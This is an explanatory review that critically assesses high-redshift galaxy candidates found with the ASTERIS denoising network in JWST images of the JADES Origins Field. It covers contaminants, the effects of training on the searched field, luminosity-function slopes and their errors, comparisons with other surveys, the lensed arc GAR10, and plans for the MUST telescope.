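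Recovering the confirmed galaxies was a necessary but easy check, because astronomers take spectra of bright galaxies first. The brightest candidate, JADES-GS-z14-0, is at z = 14.32 in the ASTERIS list and 14.18 according to its spectrum. Fainter galaxies can only be compared with earlier images. The galaxy that Robertson and colleagues put at z = 12.93 is at 13.05 in the ASTERIS list, where it is also about 30% fainter. Different corrections for light outside the measuring circle could explain the difference in brightness.

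Some of the less certain candidates had also been reported before. *The Cosmos in its Infancy* (2023), an earlier JADES search, put one at z = 14.44, while the ASTERIS list gives 14.84. The earlier paper described it as faint and diffuse, with a larger galaxy, much nearer to us, within 1.5 arcseconds of it on the sky. Finding it again in denoised images supports its existence, but is not fully independent evidence of its distance, because both searches used Webb images of the same field.

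### How old and how far away

Press coverage describes the candidates as more than 13 billion light-years away and dates them to 200 to 500 million years after the Big Bang. Both figures depend slightly on the assumed expansion rate and matter content of the universe. The table gives the range between figures calculated with the ASTERIS team's values and those calculated with the values that Hainline and colleagues took from the Planck satellite.

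| Redshift | Time after the Big Bang (million years) | Light-travel time (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 540 | 12.9–13.3 |
| 12 | 360–370 | 13.1–13.4 |
| 16 | 240–250 | 13.2–13.6 |
| 21 | 160–170 | 13.3–13.6 |

"More than 13 billion light-years" refers to how long the light has travelled. It is correct for the whole list with the Planck values, but only above a redshift of about 10 with the team's own values. The galaxies are much farther away today because space has kept expanding. EarthSky (2026) gives a current distance of 33.8 billion light-years for a galaxy at z = 14.44.

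The quoted range of 200 to 500 million years after the Big Bang is a reasonable rounding. The largest group has a median redshift of 9.51, which corresponds to almost exactly 500 million years, so about 60 of the candidates are slightly later than the range. The candidate at z = 21.04 would be earlier than the range if its redshift is right.

### Nearer objects that look like dropouts

Older stars produce a different drop in a galaxy's spectrum, the Balmer break, at about 0.36 to 0.4 micrometres. The expansion of the universe can stretch a nearer galaxy's Balmer break into the same filters as a more distant galaxy's Lyman break. A Balmer break at z = 2.3 falls at 1.22 micrometres, as does a Lyman break at z = 9. Lyman breaks at z = 12 and z = 16 coincide with Balmer breaks at about z = 3.3 and z = 4.7.

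The size of the drop helps distinguish the two breaks, but noise often hides it. *JWST CAPERS* (Donnan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2026), which checked early-galaxy candidates with spectra, reports that a Balmer break in a star-forming galaxy rarely exceeds 1.5 magnitudes. The ASTERIS team's minimum of 1.3 magnitudes is slightly below that, so the first rule alone cannot exclude every Balmer break.

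Denoising can remove candidates as well as add them, because better images in the bluer filters can show that a source is closer than it seemed. Guo and colleagues describe one source that had no convincing signal in F090W in an ordinary stack, with an S/N below 2, and a best redshift of 9.45. In the denoised image, the S/N rose to 4.7. A galaxy at z = 9.45 should be dark in that filter, so the best redshift fell to 2.08, and the team removed the source from its candidates.

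The network can also make the opposite error by removing a nearby galaxy's weak F090W light as noise, which would make the galaxy look like a dropout. It cleans each filter separately, so it does not use a source's brightness in F277W when it processes F090W. In the idealised example of a network with a prior of one source per 1,000 positions, a 2σ signal shrinks to 0.01σ, less than the remaining scatter in blank sky, so the measurement would look like a very strict non-detection.

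ASTERIS is not that ideal network, and its tests with artificial stars found no systematic loss of light. But neither those tests nor the ones in the Origins Field measured how often the search mistakes a nearby galaxy for a distant one. In the Origins Field, the team added artificial galaxies only at redshifts from 7 to 25, which shows how many early galaxies the search misses. Adding artificial faint galaxies with Balmer breaks to the raw exposures, then denoising and selecting as usual, would directly measure how often nearby galaxies are mistaken for distant ones.

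Dust can also make a nearer galaxy look more distant, because it dims blue light more than red. The candidate at z = 17.08 could instead be a dwarf galaxy at z = 2.1, with stars totalling 25 million times the Sun's mass and enough dust to dim its visible light by a factor of nearly 60, which is a lot for such a small galaxy. Guo and colleagues call the higher redshift "far more probable" and give a probability of 0.9 that the source lies at z = 8 or higher.

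Odds of nine to one are less secure than they sound, because the calculation assumes that every redshift is equally likely before the data are considered. If dusty dwarfs with this apparent brightness and colour were 100 times as common as galaxies at z = 17, the odds would be 9 to 100, and the probability of the distant solution would fall to 8%. Nobody knows the true ratio for objects this faint, so the candidate is worth following up but far from established.

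Strong emission lines can also imitate a break by making a galaxy look brighter in the redder filters. Medium-width filters help reveal these lines, because a line raises the measured brightness more in a narrower filter than in a wide one. The Origins Field has seven medium-width filters, more than most deep fields. *The impact of medium-width bands on the selection* (2025), an independent search of the field, also used them and published the best alternative redshift below 6 for each of its candidates. A similar column in the ASTERIS table would have been useful.

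Brown dwarfs, objects with too little mass to shine steadily like stars, are a smaller concern. Methane and water in their atmospheres absorb parts of the infrared, leaving gaps in their spectra that can look like a break. The paper describes no separate test for them, but many cool brown dwarfs are so red between F277W and F444W that they should fail the colour rules. A brown dwarf as faint as most ASTERIS candidates would also have to lie thousands of light-years outside the Milky Way's disk, where brown dwarfs are scarce.

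### Training on the field being searched

ASTERIS was trained partly on exposures of the same field in which it then found the candidates. The paper's list of training data includes Origins Field exposures from all ten of NIRCam's detectors, with none held out. The only filters missing are F200W and F356W, which have 12 exposures each, too few to form a training pair. The paper's statement that test data stayed out of the training set applies to the tests on other observations, not to this search.

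Training ASTERIS on the same field it processes may help, because the network learns from the mixture of noise and sources found there. In most uses of machine learning, this overlap would be a serious flaw, because a program could memorise the labels on its training pictures, but ASTERIS was trained without labels.

The network could still memorise chance fluctuations. However, because the program drew the training targets at random, a memorised image would roughly equal the average of all the exposures, which is the ordinary stack. A fluctuation would then be no brighter than in that stack, but it could look more significant if the network had smoothed the sky around it.

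The selection rules give better protection. An F200W dropout needs an S/N above 5 in at least three of four redder filters. Suppose that denoising produced false 5σ signals at one position in 1,000 in each filter. If the filters' errors were independent, at least three filters would show a false signal at the same place in only about one position in 250 million, and the field has room for only about a million separate measuring circles. Errors that recur in several filters, such as scattered light near a bright star, would be a greater risk, and inspection by eye is the main way to catch them.

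Most of the 162 candidates are therefore probably real objects, even if the network memorised some of its training data. Their distances are much less certain because they depend on the absence of light in one to four filters. Repeating the search with a network trained without any Origins Field data would show how much the overlap between training and search data matters, but the paper does not report such a test.

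### How earlier candidates fared

Webb's first images produced many candidates, and spectra soon confirmed some and refuted others. According to *Deep Spectroscopic Follow-Up of Maisie's Galaxy* (2026), Maisie's Galaxy was the first of these to be confirmed, at z = 11.416. CEERS-93316, a candidate at z ≈ 16, turned out to be a dusty galaxy at z = 4.91. *How JWST is Revolutionizing Our View of Early Galaxy Formation* (2026) explains that its strong emission lines had looked like a break. At that redshift, the brightest oxygen line falls at 2.96 micrometres, inside F277W, and the main hydrogen line at 3.88 micrometres, inside both F356W and F410M. The same review considers carefully selected candidates between z = 7 and z = 14 generally reliable.

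Other candidates proved distant, but less so than expected. *A search for the first galaxies across >0.6 deg² of JWST imaging* (2026) reports that a bright candidate estimated at z of about 15 had a true redshift of 13.5. Such overestimates are common. Donnan and colleagues found that the estimated redshifts of their confirmed galaxies were too high by 0.37 on average, and Hainline and colleagues describe the same problem. One possible cause is extra hydrogen near the galaxy, which softens the break and shifts it towards the red.

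The CAPERS programme gives the best measure of how often such candidates are as distant as they seem. Donnan and colleagues observed 327 objects that at least one catalogue had placed at z = 8.5 or higher, and obtained secure redshifts for 183, of which only 48 were that distant. The programme deliberately included doubtful objects, so this low share does not apply to carefully selected lists. The comparison of selection methods in the table is more useful. "Success" means that the estimate was within 15% of 1 + z, and "completeness" is the share of the 48 distant galaxies that a method recovered.

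| Selection method | Success | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| All redshifts equally likely beforehand | 35% | 79% |
| S/N above 5 and a strong preference for the distant fit | 69% | 51% |
| One catalogue's full set of strict rules | 58% | 75% |
| Allowance for how common galaxies are at each redshift and brightness | 77% | 69% |

ASTERIS combined the assumption in the first row with strict colour rules, so the third row is probably its nearest equivalent. At that rate, about 94 of the 162 candidates would have roughly the right redshift. This is only a rough guide. The Origins Field has more filters and much deeper images than the CAPERS fields, which should make the redshifts more accurate, but the ASTERIS candidates are also far fainter, so their redshifts should be harder to estimate.

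Candidates that appeared in more catalogues were much more likely to be confirmed. Spectra confirmed about 7% of the objects that only one CAPERS source list had selected, and all of those on five lists. Three-quarters of the ASTERIS candidates appear in neither earlier search, but this is weaker evidence against them than appearing on only one CAPERS list would be. The CAPERS lists drew on much the same images, so a candidate on only one list was often one that other teams had seen and rejected. Many of the new ASTERIS candidates were too faint for the earlier searches to detect.

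The candidates at the highest redshifts call for the most caution. CAPERS confirmed none of its candidates above z = 13. Some of them were dusty galaxies with strong emission lines, and others were small galaxies that had stopped forming stars. One target was a real galaxy at z = 14.44, but the programme could not measure its break, which fell in a gap between the spectrograph's detectors. The ASTERIS list has 20 entries above z = 13, including the confirmed JADES-GS-z14-0.

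### The record and the missing spectra

The most distant confirmed galaxy is still MoM-z14, at z = 14.44, about 280 million years after the Big Bang. STScI's *NASA Webb Pushes Boundaries of Observable Universe Closer to Big Bang* (2026) announced it in January, *EPOCHS-DR2 I* (2026) gives its redshift an uncertainty of 0.02, and Donnan and colleagues still listed it as the record in October. Ten ASTERIS candidates have higher estimated redshifts, and the four F200W dropouts would break the record by a wide margin if confirmed.

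Other searches have also found very distant candidates whose redshifts are unconfirmed. The wide-area search that found the galaxy at z = 13.5 has another candidate at about 15.8 that still lacks a spectrum, and *Strong Gravitational Lensing with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) mentions magnified candidates at z = 16 and beyond, also without spectra. Hainline and colleagues obtained a spectrum of an F200W dropout in another JADES field and estimate its redshift at about 15 to 18. The object was so faint that the spectrum ruled out several explanations that would place it nearby but could not establish its redshift.

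Newer searches cover the Origins Field as part of a larger area. Hainline and colleagues listed 2,081 candidates above z = 8 across 469 square arcminutes, using ordinary images, and had spectra for 123. Only 19 lie above z = 14, while the ASTERIS search has 11 above that redshift in about 9 square arcminutes. The ASTERIS images are much deeper than those of most of the larger area, so a higher density of candidates is expected, but contamination could also contribute to the difference.

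No spectrum of any of the new ASTERIS candidates appears to have been published. The field lies in GOODS-South, a region that *EPOCHS-DR2 I* describes as having Webb's best spectroscopic coverage, so a few useful spectra may already exist. But most of the faint candidates would take too long to observe. CAPERS prioritized galaxies of about magnitude 28 or brighter and observed each for up to 4.7 hours. An equally good spectrum of a magnitude-31 galaxy would take about 250 times as long, or nearly 1,200 hours. A strong emission line could shorten that considerably, and the brighter candidates need much less time.

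## What the candidates suggest about faint galaxies in the early universe

Astronomers convert the list of galaxies in a small field into an ultraviolet luminosity function, the number of galaxies of each brightness in a given volume of space, so that they can compare the field with other surveys and with theory. They measure brightness as absolute ultraviolet magnitude, M_UV, which removes the effect of distance. Less negative values are fainter, so a galaxy at −18 emits 6.3 times as much ultraviolet light as one at −16. Volumes are in cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years), scaled to the present size of the universe.

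The faint end of the luminosity function matters for reionisation, the period when starlight ionised the hydrogen between galaxies. Reionisation was nearly complete by a redshift of about 6, but astronomers still disagree about which sources drove it (Goolsby, Conselice and colleagues, *Tilting at the Turnover*, 2026). The supply of ionising photons depends on the total ultraviolet light from galaxies, the number of ionising photons produced for a given amount of that light, and the share of those photons that escape into intergalactic space. The luminosity function gives only the total light. Each faint galaxy contributes little, but there may be enough of them to produce most of the light. At z = 6, Goolsby and colleagues estimate that galaxies fainter than magnitude −17 emit more than half of the ultraviolet light and at least 64% of the ionising photons that star-forming galaxies produce.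 The ASTERIS candidates date from earlier, when most of the hydrogen was still neutral.

### From candidates to densities

Guo and colleagues used their tests with artificial galaxies in the JADES Origins Field to estimate the search's completeness at each brightness and redshift. Multiplying each slice of the survey's volume by the completeness there, and adding up the slices, gives the effective volume, V_eff. The density of galaxies in a magnitude bin of width ΔM is then

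Φ(M)·ΔM = Σ 1/V_eff,

where the sum runs over all the candidates in the bin.

The team's survey covers 9.08 square arcminutes. Using the team's cosmological values, that area contains about 42,000 cubic megaparsecs between z = 9 and z = 12, and almost the same volume between z = 12 and z = 16. If the search finds 78% of galaxies of a given brightness, the effective volume is 33,000 cubic megaparsecs, and each detection counts as 1.3 galaxies. If it finds 10%, the effective volume is 4,200 cubic megaparsecs, and each detection counts as ten galaxies.

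The formula treats every candidate as real, so it multiplies false detections by the same factor as real galaxies. Four false detections among the brighter candidates would add about five galaxies to the estimated total, while four among the faintest would add 40. Errors in the completeness also matter more at the faint end. If the true completeness is 13% instead of 10%, the density falls by 23%, but the same three-point error at 70% changes it by only 4%.

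Completeness, the share of galaxies the search detects, averages about 10% in the faintest bins, at M_UV = −16.1 for the F115W dropouts (z of about 9 to 12) and −16.5 for the F150W dropouts (z of about 12 to 16). The steep rise in galaxy numbers at these magnitudes comes largely from the correction for missed galaxies. Of the 125 F115W dropouts, 12 are at −18.0 or brighter and 11 are at −16.4 or fainter. The uncorrected numbers peak near −17 and fall at fainter magnitudes.

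The paper's supplement describes adding the artificial galaxies to finished mosaics of the field and then running the detection software. It does not mention denoising these galaxies. If they never passed through the network, the completeness estimate does not account for real galaxies that the network dimmed or erased, so the true completeness would be lower and the true densities higher. False or misplaced candidates raise the estimated densities, and the paper does not subtract an estimated number of them.

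### The fitted slopes

The team fitted each set of densities with a Schechter function, a standard formula that combines a power law for faint galaxies with a sharp fall for bright ones:

Φ(M) = 0.4 ln(10) · Φ* · 10^(−0.4(M − M*)(α + 1)) · exp[−10^(−0.4(M − M*))].

Φ* sets the overall density, M* is the magnitude near which the sharp fall begins, and α is the faint-end slope. A more negative α means more faint galaxies for every bright one. The team found α = −2.45 ± 0.03 for the F115W dropouts and −2.28 ± 0.02 for the F150W dropouts. It did not fit the four F200W dropouts, which are too few for a useful fit.

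With a slope of α = −2.45, the power-law factor is 10^(0.4 × 2 × 1.45) ≈ 14.5 times higher at magnitude −16 than at −18. The exponential factor raises the ratio by another 10%, so there are about 16 galaxies at −16 for every one at −18. The ratio is about 12 for a slope of −2.28 and 7 for a slope of −2.

The difference matters even more for the total light. For a slope of about −2 and a cut-off near −12, *How JWST is Revolutionizing Our View of Early Galaxy Formation* assigns roughly a third of the ultraviolet light each to galaxies brighter than −18, those between −18 and −15, and those fainter than −15. Extending the ASTERIS slope of −2.45 to the same cut-off would assign about three-quarters of the light to galaxies fainter than −15 and only 4% to those brighter than −18. Nearly all the galaxies in that calculation would be too faint for ASTERIS to have detected.

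### The quoted errors are too small

An error of 0.03 in α corresponds to an error of only 6% in the ratio of galaxies at −16 to those at −18. The team itself puts the counting error above 20% for any bin with fewer than 25 galaxies, and the ratio of two such bins is uncertain by at least 28%. Fitting several bins together helps, but there is a limit to how much. For N galaxies, even with perfectly known completeness, the smallest counting error in the slope is about

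1 / (√N · s),

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of their luminosities. The magnitudes of the 125 F115W dropouts have a standard deviation of 0.62, which makes s = 0.57 and the error about 0.16. That is five times the quoted figure. For the 33 F150W dropouts, the error is at least 0.25, more than ten times the quoted figure. The paper also gives the smaller sample the smaller error, which is the opposite of what counting statistics would produce.

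With these larger errors, the slope for z of about 9 to 12 is still steeper than −2 by nearly three times its counting error. The slope for z of about 12 to 16 differs from −2 by only about one counting error. The difference between the two ASTERIS slopes is well within the errors, so the slopes do not show a change over time.

Fixing M* is a smaller problem. The field contains too few bright galaxies to measure it, so the team adopted −20.32 from an analysis by Whitler and colleagues. If M* were −21.7, keeping the same ratio of galaxies at magnitudes −16 and −18 would require a slope of −2.49, a shift of 0.04 that is larger than the quoted error but much smaller than the counting error.

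Galaxies cluster, so a small field can by chance contain more or fewer galaxies than average, an effect called cosmic variance. Guo and colleagues estimate it at about 20% and say it does not affect their conclusions, but they leave it out of the error bars on their densities. Cosmic variance mainly affects Φ* and should affect α less, because an overdense region raises the counts at every brightness.

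Contamination could change the slope considerably if it is worse among faint candidates, as seems likely. If a third of the candidates at −16 were false or much nearer than they seem, and all those at −18 were genuine, the ratio would fall from 16 to 11 and the slope would flatten from −2.45 to −2.23. The true proportion is unknown without spectra.

### Do models predict too few faint galaxies?

Guo and colleagues say that their densities down to about −16 are higher than theoretical models predict. They cite two models from 2023 that try to explain why Webb found so many bright early galaxies. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, stars form in bursts, which make some small galaxies temporarily bright. Dekel and colleagues propose that in very dense gas, stars form too quickly for stellar winds and supernovae to stop the process. The ASTERIS team's plots also include predictions from three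 other groups, two of which published before Webb's first images.

These models cover only part of the range of predictions. *The first GLIMPSE of the faint galaxy population at Cosmic Dawn* (Chemerynska, Atek and colleagues, 2025) compared several others with galaxies behind the cluster Abell S1063. The simulations by Sun and colleagues fell slightly below those measurements too, but the SPHINX simulations predicted too many faint galaxies. An older model, which assumes that star formation closely follows the growth of dark matter, predicted a slope that steepens to −3.5 by z = 16, far steeper than ASTERIS found.

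A broader comparison suggests almost the opposite of the ASTERIS paper. *Too many or too bright?* (Fontana, Atek and colleagues, 2026), a review of galaxies at z of about 9 and above, tested models that theorists had revised after Webb's first results. Most of them predicted too many galaxies over a wide range of redshifts and brightnesses, especially at the bright end. The comparison went only as faint as magnitude −18, so it does not directly contradict a shortage in the predictions at −16. But it shows that theorists can raise the predicted number of early galaxies in several ways, including by assuming less dust, more efficient star formation or a larger share of massive stars. The predictions also differ from one another by more than the uncertainty in the observations.

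If astronomers find more faint galaxies than a particular model predicts, the model may only need different settings. According to Fontana and colleagues, the model of rapid star formation in dense gas fits the data if star formation efficiency rises from about 0.2 at z = 10 to 0.5 at z = 15. They conclude that the luminosity function alone cannot identify the right explanation, because very different physical processes can produce almost the same curve.

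### Measurements that do not use ASTERIS

Whitler and colleagues had already found steep slopes, between −2.3 and −2.5, from ordinary images in JADES data that included the Origins Field. The ASTERIS slopes agree, but this is weak confirmation because the ASTERIS team searched the same field and adapted its selection rules, galaxy models and value of M* from the earlier analysis.

Lensing surveys provide a more independent test. Chemerynska and colleagues found 105 candidates with magnitudes between about −18 and −13 in the GLIMPSE images, reaching about three magnitudes fainter than ASTERIS did in the Origins Field. They fitted a double power law, which falls less sharply at the bright end than a Schechter function, but α has the same meaning at the faint end in both.

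| Measurement | Redshift | Faint-end slope |
|---|---|---|
| ASTERIS, Guo and colleagues | 9–12 | −2.45 ± 0.03 |
| ASTERIS, Guo and colleagues | 12–16 | −2.28 ± 0.02 |
| JADES, ordinary images, Whitler and colleagues | 9–16 | −2.3 to −2.5 |
| GLIMPSE, Chemerynska and colleagues | 8.5–9.5 | −2.01 ± 0.20 |
| GLIMPSE, Chemerynska and colleagues | 11.5–15 | −2.10 ± 0.19 |
| Joint fit to 27 analyses, Fontana and colleagues | 9–14.5 | −2.31 (+0.05, −0.04) |

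The errors on the GLIMPSE slopes are much more believable. The 2025 review *Observations of the First Galaxies in the Era of JWST* lists even larger errors, with slopes of −2.00 ± 0.47 at z = 9 and −2.19 ± 0.69 at z = 11. Allowing for a counting error of 0.16, the ASTERIS slope at z of about 9 to 12 is about 1.7 standard errors steeper than the corresponding GLIMPSE slope, but within one standard error of the joint fit, which did not include the ASTERIS results.

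Chemerynska and colleagues also tested steep slopes. At z = 10, a curve from Whitler and colleagues with a slope of −2.6 predicted about 138 galaxies in the GLIMPSE field with absolute magnitudes between roughly −19 and −15. Chemerynska and colleagues found 15. At z = 14, a curve with a slope of −2.42 predicted about 62, and they found 11 across the redshift range from 11.5 to 15. Both predictions extend the curves to fainter galaxies than Whitler and colleagues had measured.

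Comparing densities is more informative than comparing slopes, because fits with different values of M* can have different slopes and still predict similar numbers of galaxies. The table shows the number of galaxies per magnitude in 1,000 cubic megaparsecs, calculated from the published curves and GLIMPSE measurements. The numbers in brackets show how many galaxies GLIMPSE detected in each bin.

| Measurement | Redshift | M_UV = −17.5 | M_UV = −16.5 |
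|---|---|---|---|
| ASTERIS fit | 9–12, median 9.5 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| GLIMPSE | 8.5–9.5 | 2.1 (12) | 5.5 (28) |
| GLIMPSE | 9.5–10.5 | 1.0 (5) | 1.2 (5) |
| Joint fit | 9.5 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| ASTERIS fit | 12–16, median 13 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| GLIMPSE | 11.5–15 | 0.3 (4) | 1.0 (5) |
| Joint fit | 13 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The ASTERIS densities are the highest at both redshifts, exceeding the joint fit by factors of 1.4 to 2 and the GLIMPSE measurements by factors of 1.3 to 9. Some of this gap could be chance, since a GLIMPSE bin with five galaxies is uncertain by about a factor of two. Fontana and colleagues find that analyses typically scatter around the joint fit by 25 to 60%, and by more beyond z = 13, partly because teams select galaxies and correct for missing ones differently. Contamination or an underestimated completeness would explain the excess at least as well as real galaxies that ordinary images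 miss. If the excess came only from real galaxies, GLIMPSE should have found similar densities, because it uses lensing to reach fainter galaxies than ASTERIS does.

GLIMPSE alone cannot settle the matter. It covers only about 8,000 cubic megaparsecs at z = 9 and 19,000 at z = 13, and Chemerynska and colleagues estimate its cosmic variance at 34 to 50%. Its densities also depend on a model of the cluster's mass, and its candidates lack spectra too. The choice of method affects the slope even when teams use the same images. Goolsby and colleagues processed the GLIMPSE images independently, and Fontana and colleagues describe Goolsby's slope as in line with −2.31, which is steeper than the slope Chemerynska and colleagues found.

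Chemerynska and colleagues left their faintest bin of galaxies out of the fit because its completeness was only about 10%. Guo and colleagues, the ASTERIS team, report the same completeness in their faintest bins but do not mention leaving them out. Repeating the ASTERIS fit without those bins would show how much the steep slopes depend on them.

ASTERIS could still help astronomers check lensing results at magnitude −16, which is fainter than the usual limit for unlensed fields. Goolsby and colleagues put that limit at about −17 for z of 6 to 10. The Origins Field provides two to five times the volume of GLIMPSE and needs no lens model, so its errors are largely different from those of lensing surveys. Spectra or a second denoised field would first have to support the ASTERIS densities.

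The evidence for many faint galaxies in the early universe does not depend on ASTERIS. Even a slope of −2 is much steeper than the −1.59 that *The UV luminosity function at 1.6 < z < 2.2 from UVCANDELS* (2026) reports for z of about 1.9. At z of about 7, *A GLIMPSE of the 99%* finds a slope of −1.98 and no clear sign that galaxy numbers stop rising before magnitude −12.3. At z = 6, Goolsby and colleagues see no turnover down to −13.5, but can confidently rule one out only at magnitudes brighter than about −15 to −16, depending on how sharply the numbers would fall.

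The number of galaxies must level off at some faint magnitude, because with a slope of −2 or steeper their total light would otherwise grow without limit. The ASTERIS candidates reach an absolute magnitude of only about −16, which is too bright to show where that happens. Faint galaxies may also supply too many ionising photons. *A GLIMPSE of the 99%* calculates that they could have kept the universe ionised at z = 7, but that with some published values for their photon production and escape, reionisation would have finished by z of about 8, earlier than other evidence allows. If a slope as steep as −2.45 continued to such faint galaxies, it would make that conflict worse, unless fewer ionising photons escaped from each galaxy.

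## Release, later use and plans for other telescopes

### What the team released

Guo and colleagues released enough for another group to run ASTERIS without training it. The Python code is on GitHub. Zenodo, a public research archive, holds the version of the code they used for the paper, some demonstration data, the Subaru exposures and the trained models for NIRCam and MOIRCS. The Webb exposures are in the telescope's own public archive, and a data file published with the paper lists the candidate galaxies.

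The ASTERIS paper's availability statement does not specify a licence, so a group should check the terms before building the code into its own software. The statement also does not list the denoised images of the JADES Origins Field. Anyone who wants to inspect the candidates in those images would have to process the exposures again, and grouping the exposures differently would give slightly different results.

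Running a trained model requires little hardware. The team's four 40-gigabyte graphics cards processed four patches of 800 by 800 pixels at a time. One such card should therefore process one patch at a time and take about 72 seconds for an image that took the team 18 seconds. Retraining takes longer, about 104 card-hours per model, or 208 for the two models that NIRCam needs. Suitable data may be harder to find than computing time, because training requires at least 16 exposures of each field and checking the result requires a much deeper image.

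Calibration software also changes. The team trained the NIRCam models on images it had processed with version 1.15.1 of Webb's pipeline, but its next paper used version 1.18.1 and a newer correction for scattered light. Such changes alter the noise in the images, so a group with newer images should repeat the test with artificial sources before relying on the released models.

### GAR10, a lensed arc behind Abell S1063

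In June 2026, the team reported a candidate galaxy it had found with ASTERIS in the GLIMPSE images. *A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10* names it GAR10, for "GLIMPSE Arc at z ≈ 10". Six of the seven authors work at Tsinghua. The seventh, Jose Diego of the Instituto de Física de Cantabria in Spain, had modelled the cluster's gravitational lens.

The team combined denoised images from three long-wavelength filters and searched the result for sources. GAR10 met the colour criteria for an F115W dropout in the denoised images but not in the original ones.

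GAR10 consists of two close knots and a fainter trail, beside a bright galaxy in the cluster. To remove that galaxy's light, the team returned to the original images, because a model of a galaxy's shape fits better when the noise is unaltered. They fitted a series of ellipses to the galaxy, subtracted them, masked the sources that emerged, and fitted the galaxy again. They then measured the two knots together in a circle with a radius of 0.2 arcseconds and used the EAZY program to estimate a redshift of 9.94, with an uncertainty of about 0.3.

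EAZY's model galaxies did not reproduce GAR10's brightness in the F200W filter. The team tried two explanations. One is very blue light from stars with almost no elements heavier than helium. The other is a burst of star formation so young and hot that glowing helium and carbon gas add strong emission lines to the light in that filter.

Estimates of the galaxy's true brightness and mass also depend on the lens model. In the team's preferred model, the line of greatest magnification passes between the two knots, making them two images of the same object. The median magnification is 43, with a likely range of 23 to 121. This model gives the neighbouring cluster galaxy a mass of about 300 billion Suns, which the team suspects is too high. If the neighbour is lighter, the line misses the knots and the magnification is about 10.

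| | Metal-poor stars | Emission lines |
|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 10.75 | 10.45 |
| Heavy elements compared with the Sun | about 1/3,600 | about 1/35 |
| Absolute ultraviolet magnitude, magnified 43 times | −15.8 | −15.3 |
| Absolute ultraviolet magnitude, magnified 10 times | −17.4 | −16.9 |
| Mass of stars, magnified 43 times | 6.6 million Suns | 0.6 million Suns |
| Mass of stars, magnified 10 times | 29 million Suns | 2.6 million Suns |

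Both explanations have problems. The best-fitting metal-poor model has nearly the lowest metal content that the team allowed. It also changes the galaxy's estimated redshift to 11.33, where the Lyman break falls at 1.50 micrometres and removes about half the light in F150W, making F200W look bright by comparison. For the emission-line model, the team allowed only ages of 1 to 3 million years and redshifts that put the main lines inside F200W, but the modelled lines are still too weak to produce all the extra light. The team calls both models exploratory and rightly does not claim to have found first-generation stars.

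A spectrum from NIRSpec, Webb's near-infrared spectrograph, could distinguish between them. Strong helium emission would point to very hot stars, and carbon lines would show that earlier stars had already enriched the gas. A steep, smooth spectrum without strong lines would favour the metal-poor model. The spectrum could also confirm the redshift. GAR10's published luminosity corresponds to an apparent magnitude of about 28, bright enough for programmes like CAPERS to observe, unlike most of the new candidates in the Origins Field.

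### Finding on denoised images, measuring on originals

The team found and measured its Origins Field candidates on denoised images. For GAR10, it found the source on denoised images but took the brightness values for the redshift from the originals. This is better practice because if the network has dimmed or reshaped a source, the error can affect whether astronomers notice it, but not the brightness they publish. The error bars also come from images whose noise astronomers know how to measure.

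The practice works for GAR10 because the source is fairly bright. In the emission-line model, GAR10 is about 53% brighter in F200W than its starlight alone would make it, and the team puts this excess at 4.4 times the noise. The total F200W signal is therefore about 13 times the noise in the original images. A source one magnitude below the ordinary 5σ limit would reach only 2σ in those images, and an uncertainty of half its brightness is too large to establish a Lyman break. The practice therefore offers little help with the faintest objects that ASTERIS finds.

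The same figures raise doubts about how much ASTERIS contributed to finding GAR10. The team says denoising allowed GAR10 to meet the colour criteria for selection. But GAR10 apparently failed those criteria in the original images before the team had subtracted the neighbouring galaxy, and after subtraction the same images showed a clear break. The paper does not report whether GAR10 would have met the criteria in the subtracted images without denoising. If it would have, an ordinary search that removed the cluster galaxies first could have found it too.

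Measuring brightness in the original images does not remove selection bias, because the denoised and original images come from the same exposures. Suppose sources with a true brightness of 3σ enter the catalogue only if noise lifts them above 4σ. Those that enter will have an average measured brightness of 4.5σ, which is 50% too bright. If the noise in the denoised image closely follows the noise in the original, measuring the sources in the original will repeat most of that error.

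The bias can also create a false break in searches for dropouts. A nearby galaxy with a true F115W signal of 2σ has a 16% chance of measuring below 1σ, and these searches select the galaxies that do. Checking the same F115W exposures again would show the same low signal.

Selecting and measuring sources on separate exposures would solve both problems, though it would reduce depth somewhat. In GLIMPSE, for example, the team could select sources from 84 denoised F115W exposures and measure them on the other 84, provided that it split the exposures in the other filters the same way.

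### Other users and the plans for MUST

As of early December 2026, no group outside the original team appears to have published a search for astronomical objects with ASTERIS, though smaller uses may have been missed. The star-sensor study adapted the network but tested it on simulated images. GAR10 is also a limited test of how well the method generalizes, because part of the original training data came from the GLIMPSE survey.

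The only future telescope named in the publicity is the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST). In its press release, Tsinghua University describes ASTERIS as "poised to become a universal platform for next-generation missions" such as MUST. The two projects also share researchers. Zheng Cai, who led the astronomy side of ASTERIS, is listed as project manager in the project news accompanying MUST's *A collaboration to push the boundaries of cosmos mapping*. *From Large Telescopes to the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST)* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the telescope to other astronomers, and Song Huang is also an ASTERIS author.

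MUST will take spectra, not deep images. Its 6.5-metre mirror will feed thousands of optical fibres, each carrying light from one object to a spectrograph. MUST's home page lists at least 10,000 fibres and first light in 2029. Speaking for the project in the talk *MUltiplexed Survey Telescope*, Zhao (2024) gave 20,000 fibres and first light in the early 2030s. According to Universe Today, construction is under way on a site 4,380 metres above sea level.

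An imaging method could still help such a telescope choose its targets, since astronomers must know where to point each fibre. Cleaner images might give them more reliable colours and fewer false sources. But the main problem is a shortage of spectra, not targets. MUST's *Establishment of University-level Astronomy Technology Center* argues that large imaging surveys urgently need matching spectra, and Universe Today contrasts the billions of galaxies that the Rubin Observatory will catalogue with the 5,000 spectra that today's best survey instrument can take at once. Finding more faint galaxies would increase the number that lack spectra.

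MUST could not confirm the early galaxies that ASTERIS has found. Zhao gives MUST's wavelength range as 0.36 to 1 micrometre. Above a redshift of 7.2, the Lyman break lies beyond 1 micrometre, so MUST would detect almost no light from any of the 162 candidates.

Another possibility is to train a similar network on repeated exposures of spectra. The present network takes a stack of images as input, so spectra would require a new design as well as new training. Tsinghua University argues in *Unveiling the Dark Universe*, a feature about MUST, that traditional software struggles with petabytes of noisy data. This supports using AI on MUST's data, but the ASTERIS press release does not specify whether the team would denoise spectra, target images or both.

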